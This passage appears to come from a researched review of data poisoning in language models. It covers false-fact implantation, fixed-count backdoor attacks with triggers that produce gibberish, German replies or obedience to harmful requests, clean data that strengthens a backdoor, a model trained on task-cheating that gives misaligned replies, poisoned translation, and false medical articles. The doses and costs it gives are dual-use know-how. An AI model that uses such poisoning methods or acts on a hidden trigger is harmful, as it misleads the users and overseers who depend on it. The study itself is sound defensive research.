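The researchers then mixed the altered samples with 49 or 99 times as much general Wikipedia text. They call their findings robust to this dilution, and long-tail topics did remain more vulnerable than well-known ones, but the damage shrank. Their charts for the 99-to-1 mix show a rise of less than 20 points on well-known topics, compared with 34.9 without dilution. Little of the added text can have been about the altered facts, so the test shows what happens when an error is surrounded by unrelated material.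 It is weaker evidence about an error that competes with true statements of the same fact.

Consistent errors did more damage than scattered ones, but the gap was smaller than the analysis suggests. Without clean text, the poison pills needed 13.8% fewer samples than random alterations to do the same damage. The gap may be small partly because the measure counts any wrong answer, so a model merely confused by scattered errors scores as badly as one that confidently repeats the planted date. The wide margins come from the 99-to-1 mix of clean and poisoned text.

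Smaller and compressed models were also more affected. At 200 samples, the rise in wrong answers was 37.2% larger in relative terms for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models than for the 70- and 72-billion ones on well-known topics, and 63.6% larger on long-tail topics. Developers often make a compact model by pruning, which deletes parameters, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter model made this way from a 15-billion one had a rise 17.6% larger than the original's on well-known topics and 25.5% larger on long-tail ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that large models store well-known facts in several places, so that some copies survive. The results fit that explanation, but nobody looked for the copies, and small models may have learned the facts less firmly to begin with.

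Errors also spread to related subjects, as the formula suggests. When altered samples about Nvidia raised the model's errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about its rival AMD rose by about 15. Attacks on long-tail topics spread much less, with errors on neighbouring subjects rising by under 7.5 points even when errors on the target rose by about 65. Altering facts about both Nvidia and AMD damaged answers about Nvidia more than altering facts about Nvidia alone.

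General examinations hardly registered any of this. The table gives scores before fine-tuning and after 250 altered samples on well-known topics:

| Test | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 70B model, before | 70B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 47.8 | 46.3 | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.3 | 29.3 | 46.4 | 45.8 |
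| Mathematics | 50.8 | 50.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 79.6 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 86.3 |

Every score fell by 1.6 points or less. There was no matched control, so the extra training itself may have caused the losses.

### Where the wrong answer appears inside the model

Churina and colleagues came closer to the fifty-document example by varying the share of false text about each fact. They continued pretraining four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, written in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. In different runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text gave the false version.

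At 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time, and at 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time. The figure passed 55% only when at least 90% of the text was false, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract reports flips of over 55% at false shares of "50–100%", but its own results don't support this at the lower end.) The models gave fewer false answers at an even split than counting alone would predict because they had already learned most of these facts in their original pretraining. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones rather than making the models vaguer.

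The researchers also looked at how the answer forms inside the model. A language model's layers revise an internal vector one after another, and the model converts that vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion after every layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

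In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the true and false answers separated mainly in the last third of the stack. By layer 36 the average difference depended strongly on the dose:

| Share of false text | Average logit difference (true minus false) at the end | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 to +4 | true answer 20 to 55 times as probable |
| 50% | −1.5 | false answer 4 to 5 times as probable |
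| 90% | −4.5 | false answer 90 times as probable |
| 100% | −7.3 | false answer 1,500 times as probable |

The 50% row looks worse than the 27–33% of false answers the models wrote at that dose. The average can fall below zero because a few facts have reversed strongly while most have not, and many of the written answers matched neither version. Individual facts behaved very differently. On a question whose two answers were zebra and okapi, the model favoured the false one as early as layer 9, while the cheetah stayed ahead of the tiger as the fastest animal until layer 26.

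To check that the late layers matter, Churina and colleagues copied the internal vector from a clean model into the poisoned one at a single layer and let the computation continue. Copying at late layers worked best and restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This explanation is plausible, but the logit lens is imprecise for early layers, where the vector may not yet hold anything that the final conversion can turn into a word, so the facts might have changed earlier than the lens can show.

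The models also changed suddenly, keeping the right answers for long stretches of training and then flipping many of them within a short interval. When all the training text was false, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, though the batch settings they list would allow up to a million. Either amount is small, and it was spread over 52 facts. A developer could check a model halfway through an update, find nothing wrong, and release it after its answers had flipped.

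Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, while Peng and colleagues found rarely mentioned facts more fragile. The disagreement may come from what they measured. Churina's group tracked the difference in log-probability, and a well-known fact starts with a large lead, so it has further to fall. Peng's group counted wrong answers, and a weakly known fact needs a smaller fall to produce one. Churina's facts also come mainly from a collection of general-knowledge questions, so even the specialised ones may be better known than facts about a small chip maker. Neither group ran the other's test, so the question remains open.

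### A constant number of documents

These doses are all shares of a small dataset, or counts within one. An attacker who can publish only a limited number of pages needs to know whether the number required grows with the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports the surprising result that, for one kind of poison, the number stays nearly constant.

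The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on either half or twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

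The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as with gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably at any size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus.

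Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, although each was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, and long further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

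Peng found that small models are easier to corrupt, but Souly and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at similar rates at every size. They also cite an earlier study by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were more susceptible. The tasks are quite different, since a model learns a trigger as something new, while a false date has to replace something the model may have stored well.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish. It also notes that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a corpus at all, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make the page longer, so the finding matters less in practice than the headline suggests.

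### Clean text that strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data even strengthens a backdoor. The title refers to homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers in requests from a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72.0% of messages that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Extra training steps don't explain the difference, because training for as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone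 still produced no German. Fine-tuning on twenty times as many lists from the German-instructed model, with no ordinary ones, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, always under an instruction that invited the cheating. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned replies to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at about the untrained level.

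Their explanation is a small statistical model. In the poisoned data the task (continuing lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Training tends to tie the behaviour to the task, the more prominent feature, and an ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better predictor. In the formula, the fraction of the behaviour that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

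*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* runs from 0 to 1 with how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* are constants for how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones gives *L* ≈ 0.76. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness to 72% is no test of the theory.

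Quiet poisoning has no trigger, which limits how far the finding applies to it. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the data, the German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried, though they only fine-tuned two small models and have not tested pretraining. An accidental error may still come with something that works like a trigger. If one conversion program introduces the same mistake into every page it processes, and those pages share an unusual layout, training on them alongside clean pages from elsewhere might teach a model to make the mistake mainly in text with that layout. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason not to judge a suspect batch of documents only by training a model on it separately.

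### Would 250 documents plant a false fact?

The fifty-document example suggests why a trigger needs only a fixed number of documents. When the trigger is a made-up phrase, no correct text contains it, so the poisoned documents make up all of the relevant text whether the corpus holds 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

A corpus that contains a false statement usually also contains true statements about the same fact. Suppose the corpus with 40 correct definitions of dysgeusia and 10 wrong ones grows tenfold, and the correct definitions grow with it to 400. The wrong definitions are now 10 of 410, or 2.4%, and it would take 100 of them to get back to 20%. On this reasoning, the number of wrong documents needed grows with the number of true statements about that fact, which may not grow with the corpus. A larger crawl will add thousands of pages that give Nvidia's founding year. But if only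 40 pages on the whole web define a term, a larger crawl will add no more correct definitions, and 10 wrong pages would do as much harm in the large corpus as in the small one.

The useful measure of dose for a false fact is therefore the share of statements about that fact that are false, together with some minimum number of repetitions. Neither the raw count nor the share of the whole corpus is a good measure. The 0.001% in the often-quoted medical result, for instance, is a share of all training tokens, and doesn't show how much correct text surrounded each false claim.

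This is inference. No published experiment appears to have planted a fixed number of false documents about a real, documented fact and then varied the size of a full pretraining corpus. The nearest evidence comes from adding false documents to models that have already finished pretraining, and it suggests that 250 is often too few:

- *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is between two and twelve times the text in the 250 backdoor documents. Less plausible facts needed more. For plausible ones, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents if they repeated them more often.
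- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on documents about 40 false facts. The rate at which it accepted the facts was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

The curve in the second experiment flattens well short of full acceptance of the falsehood, so beyond some point adding documents may have little effect. Neither experiment quite reproduces deliberate or accidental poisoning. Both used an already trained model, and the number of true statements it had seen about each fact is unknown. Quiet errors are also plausible by definition, so they fall towards the end of the range in *Believe It or Not* where falsehoods are easier to teach.

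A direct test has been set up, but it has no results. Apertus is a family of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Apertus developers planted harmless falsehoods about Pokémon in the pretraining corpus, chosen to compete with correct statements elsewhere in it. Each falsehood appeared in 50 documents, some written as fan-site posts, some as conversations with an assistant and some as dense paragraphs that restated the claim in many ways. The developers also planted 50 conversations, each included twice, in which the assistant replies in German after a trigger. None of this text appeared in the later fine-tuning, so testing the models could show whether a planted error survives it.

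The planted documents and the models are public, but no results of the test appear to have been published as of December 2026. It would be striking if the test succeeded, because 50 documents would have outweighed the true text in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even the gibberish backdoor failed to take hold with 100 documents, twice as many.

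## Mistranslated and garbled technical terms

The clearest case of a false phrase passing from old documents into commercial chatbots is "vegetative electron microscopy", and it involved no attacker. It is not a real laboratory method, though it sounds like one. A scanning electron microscope makes an image of a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. In bacteriology, a vegetative cell is one that is growing, as opposed to a dormant spore. Both "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" are ordinary scientific terms, which helps explain how the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals.

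### Vegetative electron microscopy

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. On one page from 1959, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. When someone digitised the articles decades later, the software read across the gap and joined the words.

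The phrase next appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error. The Persian words for "scanning" (*rubeshi*) and "vegetative" (*ruyeshi*) differ by a single dot, so misreading or miswriting it can turn "scanning electron microscopy" into "vegetative electron microscopy". Commenters on Languagehat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found another sign of mistranslation: many of the affected papers print the abbreviation SEM beside the phrase, and SEM only fits "scanning". One commenter suggested that people who know the abbreviation miss the error because they fill in the right word as they skim.

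A Russian chemist was the first to object publicly to the phrase, after noticing it in a paper on wastewater in a Springer Nature journal. The chemist left a comment in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site for discussing published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found several more, most with authors in Iran. The wastewater paper matched a Persian advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram, where paper mills, businesses that produce papers to order, advertise in this way. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, after an investigation of a group of articles raised concerns about peer review and nonstandard phrases. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the term.

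Magazinov suspected that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the faulty scan and repeated it in machine-written text, which other papers then copied. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the 2017 and 2019 papers came out before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The mistranslation can explain those papers without a language model. Another Languagehat reader proposed that the two errors may have reinforced each other in later papers. A translator who doubted the odd wording could have searched for it, found it in the digitised 1959 article and concluded that it was a real term.

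Elsevier at first defended the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a February 2024 paper in its journal *Industrial Crops and Products*. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as "a way of conveying 'electron microscopy of vegetative structures'". But the sentence was about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, which is hard to call a vegetative structure. It was also summarising an earlier study, which had used scanning electron microscopy, according to a Languagehat reader who looked it up. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. When the same phrase appeared in a different paper, the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning".

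### What the language models had learned

Snoswell and colleagues gave several language models snippets of the 1950s articles and checked whether each continued with the false term "vegetative electron microscopy" or with something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, while two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers published probabilities for one version of GPT-3.5, whose 17 most likely completions all contained the term and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

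The pattern suggests that the source was in GPT-3's training data but not in that of the earlier models. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 on web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-3 was also trained on Common Crawl, so the researchers named that archive as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* adds that they could identify it only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. Outsiders have no such list for most later commercial models.

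This is reasonable evidence, but it falls short of proof. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and can memorise more of its training text, so its size may partly explain the difference. Its corpus also included collections of books whose contents OpenAI has never described in detail. Freethink overstates the result when it writes that the team has "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The test supports the first half of the theory, that models learned the phrase from digitised text, but it doesn't show whether a model then wrote the phrase into anyone's paper.

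The test also shows less about ordinary use than the headlines suggest. A model that finishes a garbled passage from 1959 in its garbled form has memorised the passage. This doesn't show that it would write "vegetative" when someone asks how to photograph the surface of a crystal, where the many correct mentions of scanning electron microscopy should easily outweigh the error. The risk is greater when a prompt already favours the error, for example when a user asks a model to polish an abstract that contains the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues report no test of such prompts.

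They call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it becomes nearly impossible to remove. Their results show it lasting through about four years of new models from two companies. Each new model probably learned the error afresh rather than inheriting it from an earlier model, because its developers drew on the same archive or on newer pages that repeated the phrase. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Freethink interviewed, expects such errors to spread further as developers train on more text that language models have written.

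The phrase entered the training data by accident, but that made it no easier to remove. As in a deliberate attack, every copy had the same wrong words, and almost no document contradicted them until people began writing about the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a developer could filter out every document containing the phrase, but this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense, including their own. Keeping those articles may be the better remedy, because a model trained on them can learn that the term is a mistake, even if it can still recite the garbled passage. No one appears to have published the same test on 2026 models, so we don't know whether the publicity has had that effect. The claim that the phrase may be permanently embedded is a guess based on models released in 2024 or earlier.

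### Tortured phrases

Other garbled terms in the scientific literature come from attempts to hide copying. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to strange wording that replaces an established term. Plagiarism checkers mostly look for matching strings of words, so paraphrasing software evades them by swapping words for synonyms one at a time. It does this even to technical terms, which lose their meaning when their words are replaced separately.

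| Tortured phrase | Usual term | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence | |
| colossal information | big data | datasets too large for ordinary tools |
| arbitrary timberland | random forest | a prediction method that combines many decision trees |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise | how far a measurement stands out from random disturbance |
| gullible Bayes | naive Bayes | a simple method of sorting items by probability |

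In May 2021 the researchers searched a large index of scientific literature for 30 such phrases. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, also published by Elsevier, had the most matching papers. Its median time to accept a paper had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The researchers thought skilled scientists were unlikely to invent such terms, and suspected that the terms came from software for translating, rewriting or generating text. They also found free websites that turn normal prose into this sort of writing.

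The phrases are now common enough to be a source of training text themselves. Cabanac built a tool that searches 130 million publications for them every week, and he reports in *Problematic Paper Screener* that it has played a part in more than 1,000 retractions. A scan with the tool found tortured phrases in 6,583 papers published by the engineering society IEEE, according to *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025). Developers of corpora such as Dolma 3 deliberately collect academic papers, and Alber and colleagues treated peer review as a sign of a stable source, but most of the papers with tortured phrases had also been peer reviewed.

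No study appears to have measured whether language models learn these phrases. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, warn that such text could corrupt the training data of future scientific models, but they don't test the claim. There is some reason to expect a weak effect, because paraphrasing software rarely settles on one wrong version of a term. Cabanac and colleagues' list has five words for "signal" and three for "noise", including the correct words, which combine into 14 wrong versions of "signal to noise". Each wrong version competes with the others and with a very common correct term. "Vegetative electron microscopy", by contrast, always has the same three words.

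More likely, models learn to link the phrases to the correct terms. A model trained on many papers containing these phrases may treat "counterfeit consciousness" as another name for artificial intelligence and summarise a plagiarised paper without comment. This is also an inference.

Because tortured phrases are so odd, software can find many of them. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used a language model's predictions to search for phrases that nobody had yet catalogued. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in its test data, and 61% of what it flagged was genuine, so experts still had to check the results. Maiti and colleagues use SciBERT, a model that trained on 1.14 million scientific papers. It hides each token of a phrase in turn and estimates the token's probability from the words around it. The score is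 the average of the logarithms,

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ log P(token *i* given the other tokens),

and the program flags any phrase that scores below −8. An average of −8 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3,000 per token. The researchers kept this limit fixed, because in a paper written entirely in tortured prose a limit based on the paper's own average would make the odd phrases look normal.

Restoring the original term was much harder than noticing an error. On 300 sentence pairs, 40% from real papers and the rest made by deliberate synonym swaps, SciBERT alone never recovered the right term. When the program could also search the source document, it recovered 23.67% of the terms.

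The score only catches a wrong phrase if it is improbable in its context. It would flag "arbitrary timberland" in a statistics paper, but it would probably miss "narcolepsy" in a health article that should say "insomnia", because "narcolepsy" often appears in health articles.

### Poisoned translation systems

An attack can also aim to cause a mistranslation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, studied the dedicated translation systems of the time, which learned from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Such a system needs many pairs to translate well from German to English, but text in a single language is much easier to find, so developers use back-translation. They take ordinary English sentences, have a second system translate them into German, and train the main system to turn the machine-made German back into the original English. This improves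 quality considerably, and the best systems in translation competitions relied on it.

It also means that English text with no German translation can change how the system translates. The researchers altered English sentences by adding a word to a name, as in "dopey Albert Einstein". If the reverse system translates the sentence faithfully, the German also contains a word for "dopey", and the main system learns a correct translation. But translation systems sometimes skip words. When the reverse system skips "dopey", plain "Albert Einstein" in German is paired with "dopey Albert Einstein" in English, and the main system learns to add the insult when it translates the plain German name. A second, weaker effect occurs because a translation system also learns which English words tend to appear together. Enough sentences about a "wholesome cigarette" make that phrase more probable whatever the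 German says.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a system on 200,000 sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences, with 1,024 altered sentences mixed in. They had it translate German sentences about each subject and counted how often the added word appeared. One version of the attack used the altered sentences as they were, and the other used only those in which the reverse system had skipped the added word.

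| Planted phrase | Mentions of the name or noun in the clean training text | Success, all altered sentences | Success, only sentences with the word skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| madman Van Gogh | 14 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| dopey Albert Einstein | 21 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| wholesome cigarette | 77 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| flat earth | 342 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The success rate in the third column falls steadily as the number of clean mentions rises. "Flat" was also common in the clean text, with 293 mentions compared with 6 for "madman", so the system had many correct translations of both words to counter the planted phrase. The attack needed many altered sentences to work. With 64 of them, used as they were, the success rate was below 10% for every phrase.

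A larger system, trained on 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences, almost entirely resisted the simple version of the attack, with 1,024 altered sentences putting "dopey" before Einstein's name in only 0.7% of translations. The version with skipped words still worked, and began to have an effect at about 256 sentences. The attack could not be detected from general translation quality. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, the attacked system reached 33.5 and a clean one 33.1.

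Wang and colleagues tried to protect the system by repeating the trusted sentence pairs during training, so that it relied less on the English text from the web. This only partly worked. In the larger system, the attack still succeeded 43% of the time when every pair appeared eight times. In the smaller system, enough repetition to weaken the attack lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points, though the score stayed well above the 18.9 of a system trained on the pairs alone.

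These planted words are easier to notice than a swapped technical term would be, because anyone who checks a few translations about Einstein will see "dopey". The experiments did not include a swapped term, but they show that a translation system can learn to write something its source sentence does not contain, which is also what happens when a term is mistranslated.

Many people now translate with general language models, which don't need back-translation. These models learn to translate mostly from the multilingual text in their pretraining corpus, including pages that give the same content in two languages, so Wang's percentages don't apply to them. The gap that opens when a reverse system skips a word may not occur. The second effect, in which repeated wording becomes more probable, still does, because that is how language models learn. The same wrong term can then appear in a model's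 translations, summaries and answers to questions.

### Languages with little training text

The comparison between the two systems is the best evidence here that less text makes a system more vulnerable. The same 1,024 altered sentences succeeded 68.8% of the time in the small system and 0.7% in the large one. The clean text mentioned Einstein 21 times in the small system and 724 times in the large one. However, the altered sentences also made up about 0.5% of the English text in the small system and only 0.02% in the large one, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of correct mentions from that of dilution. The table above helps because dilution was the same for all four phrases, and the frequent words were still much harder to corrupt.

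The researchers imitated a language with little text by using less German data, and left truly small languages to later work. They also argue that developers working on a small language are likely to use all the text they can get, including text from dubious sources. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Specialist terms are especially rare in such a language. The long-tail effect already makes little-known subjects easier to corrupt in English, and the same subject may have a hundred times fewer pages in Icelandic or Khmer. Suppose 30 Icelandic pages use the correct term for a medical device, while ten shopping sites carry reworded versions of a machine-translated product leaflet with the wrong term. A quarter of the pages are then wrong, though nobody intended it. In English, the same ten pages would be a tiny share of many thousands.

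Volunteers may also correct mistakes more slowly in languages other than English. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could typically corrupt a larger share of Wikipedia articles in other languages than in English. To correct a wrong term, a reader has to know both the subject and its vocabulary in that language, and some subjects may have very few such readers.

When a language has too little training text, one common remedy is to machine-translate English documents into it and train on the result. This can make the problem worse if the software always picks the same wrong word for a term, because the translated documents may outnumber all the pages native speakers have written on the subject. Checking the English originals would not reveal the error.

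Knowledge learned from English text only partly protects a model from these errors. A model can often use a fact it learned in one language to answer a question in another, so it may describe a scanning electron microscope correctly in Persian even if few Persian pages explain one. But it has to learn the instrument's Persian name from Persian or bilingual text, and each mistyped dot there adds an example of the wrong word.

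## False medical knowledge

The garbled terms entered training data by accident, and researchers traced their history afterwards. In medicine, researchers have planted falsehoods in training text and measured what the models wrote. The best-known experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by Alber and colleagues, is the source of the often-quoted figure of 0.001%. It is good evidence that a small amount of false text can change what a model writes about medicine, but it doesn't support the broader claims in headlines about it.

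### 150,000 false articles

Alber and colleagues chose 20 concepts from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications). In each field they attacked ten concepts and kept the other ten as controls. TechSpot reports that The Pile, the corpus they used, mentions the 60 concepts more than 14 million times. The number of mentions varies widely, with terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure the most common and the names of particular drugs among the rarest.

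OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote 5,000 false articles about each attacked concept. This produced 50,000 articles per field for less than $100, and 150,000 in total. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated real research papers, but their advice contradicted accepted medicine. NYU Langone, where the study's senior author works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. Surgeons do sometimes keep patients awake for this operation, but they numb the scalp, so a careless reader could mistake the claim for a version of real practice.

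The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one on the unaltered corpus and six on poisoned versions in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the text. The paper's supplement shows that these doses are shares of all training tokens. TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on a medical topic, which would make them much smaller. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.5% is about 157 million tokens. The 50,000 false articles for one field contain only about 30 million tokens, so a model trained on each one about five times on average at the lower dose and ten times at the higher dose.

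To test the models, the researchers gave each one a few opening words, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. They read hundreds of these passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. The poisoned models wrote harmful passages about the attacked concepts more often than the clean model did.

The poisoned models also wrote more harmful passages about medical subjects that nobody had attacked. Errors about Nvidia spread to AMD in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, but the medical result may have a different cause. Peng's altered samples each repeated one wrong detail, whereas Alber's articles could make any false claim about their concept. As a result, 5,000 articles on one operation may contain hundreds of different falsehoods, many of them contradictory. Training on them would be a poor way to teach a model one particular wrong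 fact, but it may teach a general habit of writing confident medical prose that goes against standard advice, and a model could apply that habit to any illness.

The experiment can't confirm this because its clean model trained on the ordinary corpus, with no matched set of 50,000 true articles by GPT-3.5 as a control. Some of the extra harm on unattacked subjects might therefore come from learning to imitate research papers written by GPT-3.5, whatever their content.

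### Two thousand articles about vaccines

The researchers then looked for the smallest dose that still had an effect, using larger models with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. In a summary quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, they report that replacing one million tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Those tokens, 0.001% of the corpus, came from 2,000 articles, which would fill about 1,500 pages and cost $5 to generate. The dose was 500 times smaller than the lower one in the main experiment.

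The 4.8% increase is almost certainly 4.8 percentage points rather than a relative increase. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of the model's answers were harmful at this dose. If the increase were relative, the clean model's rate would have been about 6.7%, and 1,000 passages from each model would contain roughly 70 harmful ones against 67, a gap that chance alone often produces. Yet the researchers found the increase statistically significant after reading only hundreds of passages. If the increase is in percentage points, the gap is about 70 harmful passages per 1,000 against 22, which is easy to detect in a sample of that size.

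The clean model's rate was therefore probably between 2% and 3%. The false articles made harmful passages about three times as common, but more than nine in ten passages were still harmless. A rate of 7% is too low to justify Tangermann's headline, which says that the whole model "becomes compromised". But that rate would be unacceptable in a leaflet or from a pharmacist, and the model gave no sign of which passages were harmful.

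Alber and colleagues also estimated that attacking Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They applied the same 0.001% to a larger corpus, which assumes that the effect depends on the poisoned share of the whole corpus, not of the text about vaccines. NYU Langone's summary says that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the supplement describes only models that the researchers trained themselves.

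### Unchanged examination scores

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on all five medical tests that the researchers used:

| Test | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | professional exams, such as the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts | 500 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | multiple choice | 272 |
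| MMLU, professional medicine | multiple choice | 265 |

The researchers also ran two general tests: LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Language models tend to favour answers in certain positions, such as the first option, so the researchers repeated the multiple-choice questions with the options in every possible order and averaged the results.

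Models this small, with no training in answering questions, probably do little better than guessing on licensing questions, so their scores may have had little room to fall. The equal scores are still a warning against approving a medical model based on its exam results, because the exams seldom cover the planted claims.

The researchers also tried three common ways to improve a finished model. They instructed it to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model (a dose of 0.1%) on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful passages. This is weak evidence that such methods fail, because a remedy that halved the harm at the lowest dose would lower the rate by only three or four percentage points, which a small test could miss. The models also had no training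 in following instructions, so telling them to be careful could hardly have helped. Alber and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for models with that training.

### How far the result carries

This lack of instruction training is probably the study's most important limit. Alber's models only continued text, whereas patients and doctors use chatbots that developers have fine-tuned to answer questions and to be cautious about health. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, that kind of fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company over another. If false medical claims behave the same way, the 4.8 points would shrink too. They might behave differently, because developers' fine-tuning examples are more likely to include questions about vaccines than about Boeing and Airbus. Nobody knows whether those examples would erase the falsehoods or just hide them.

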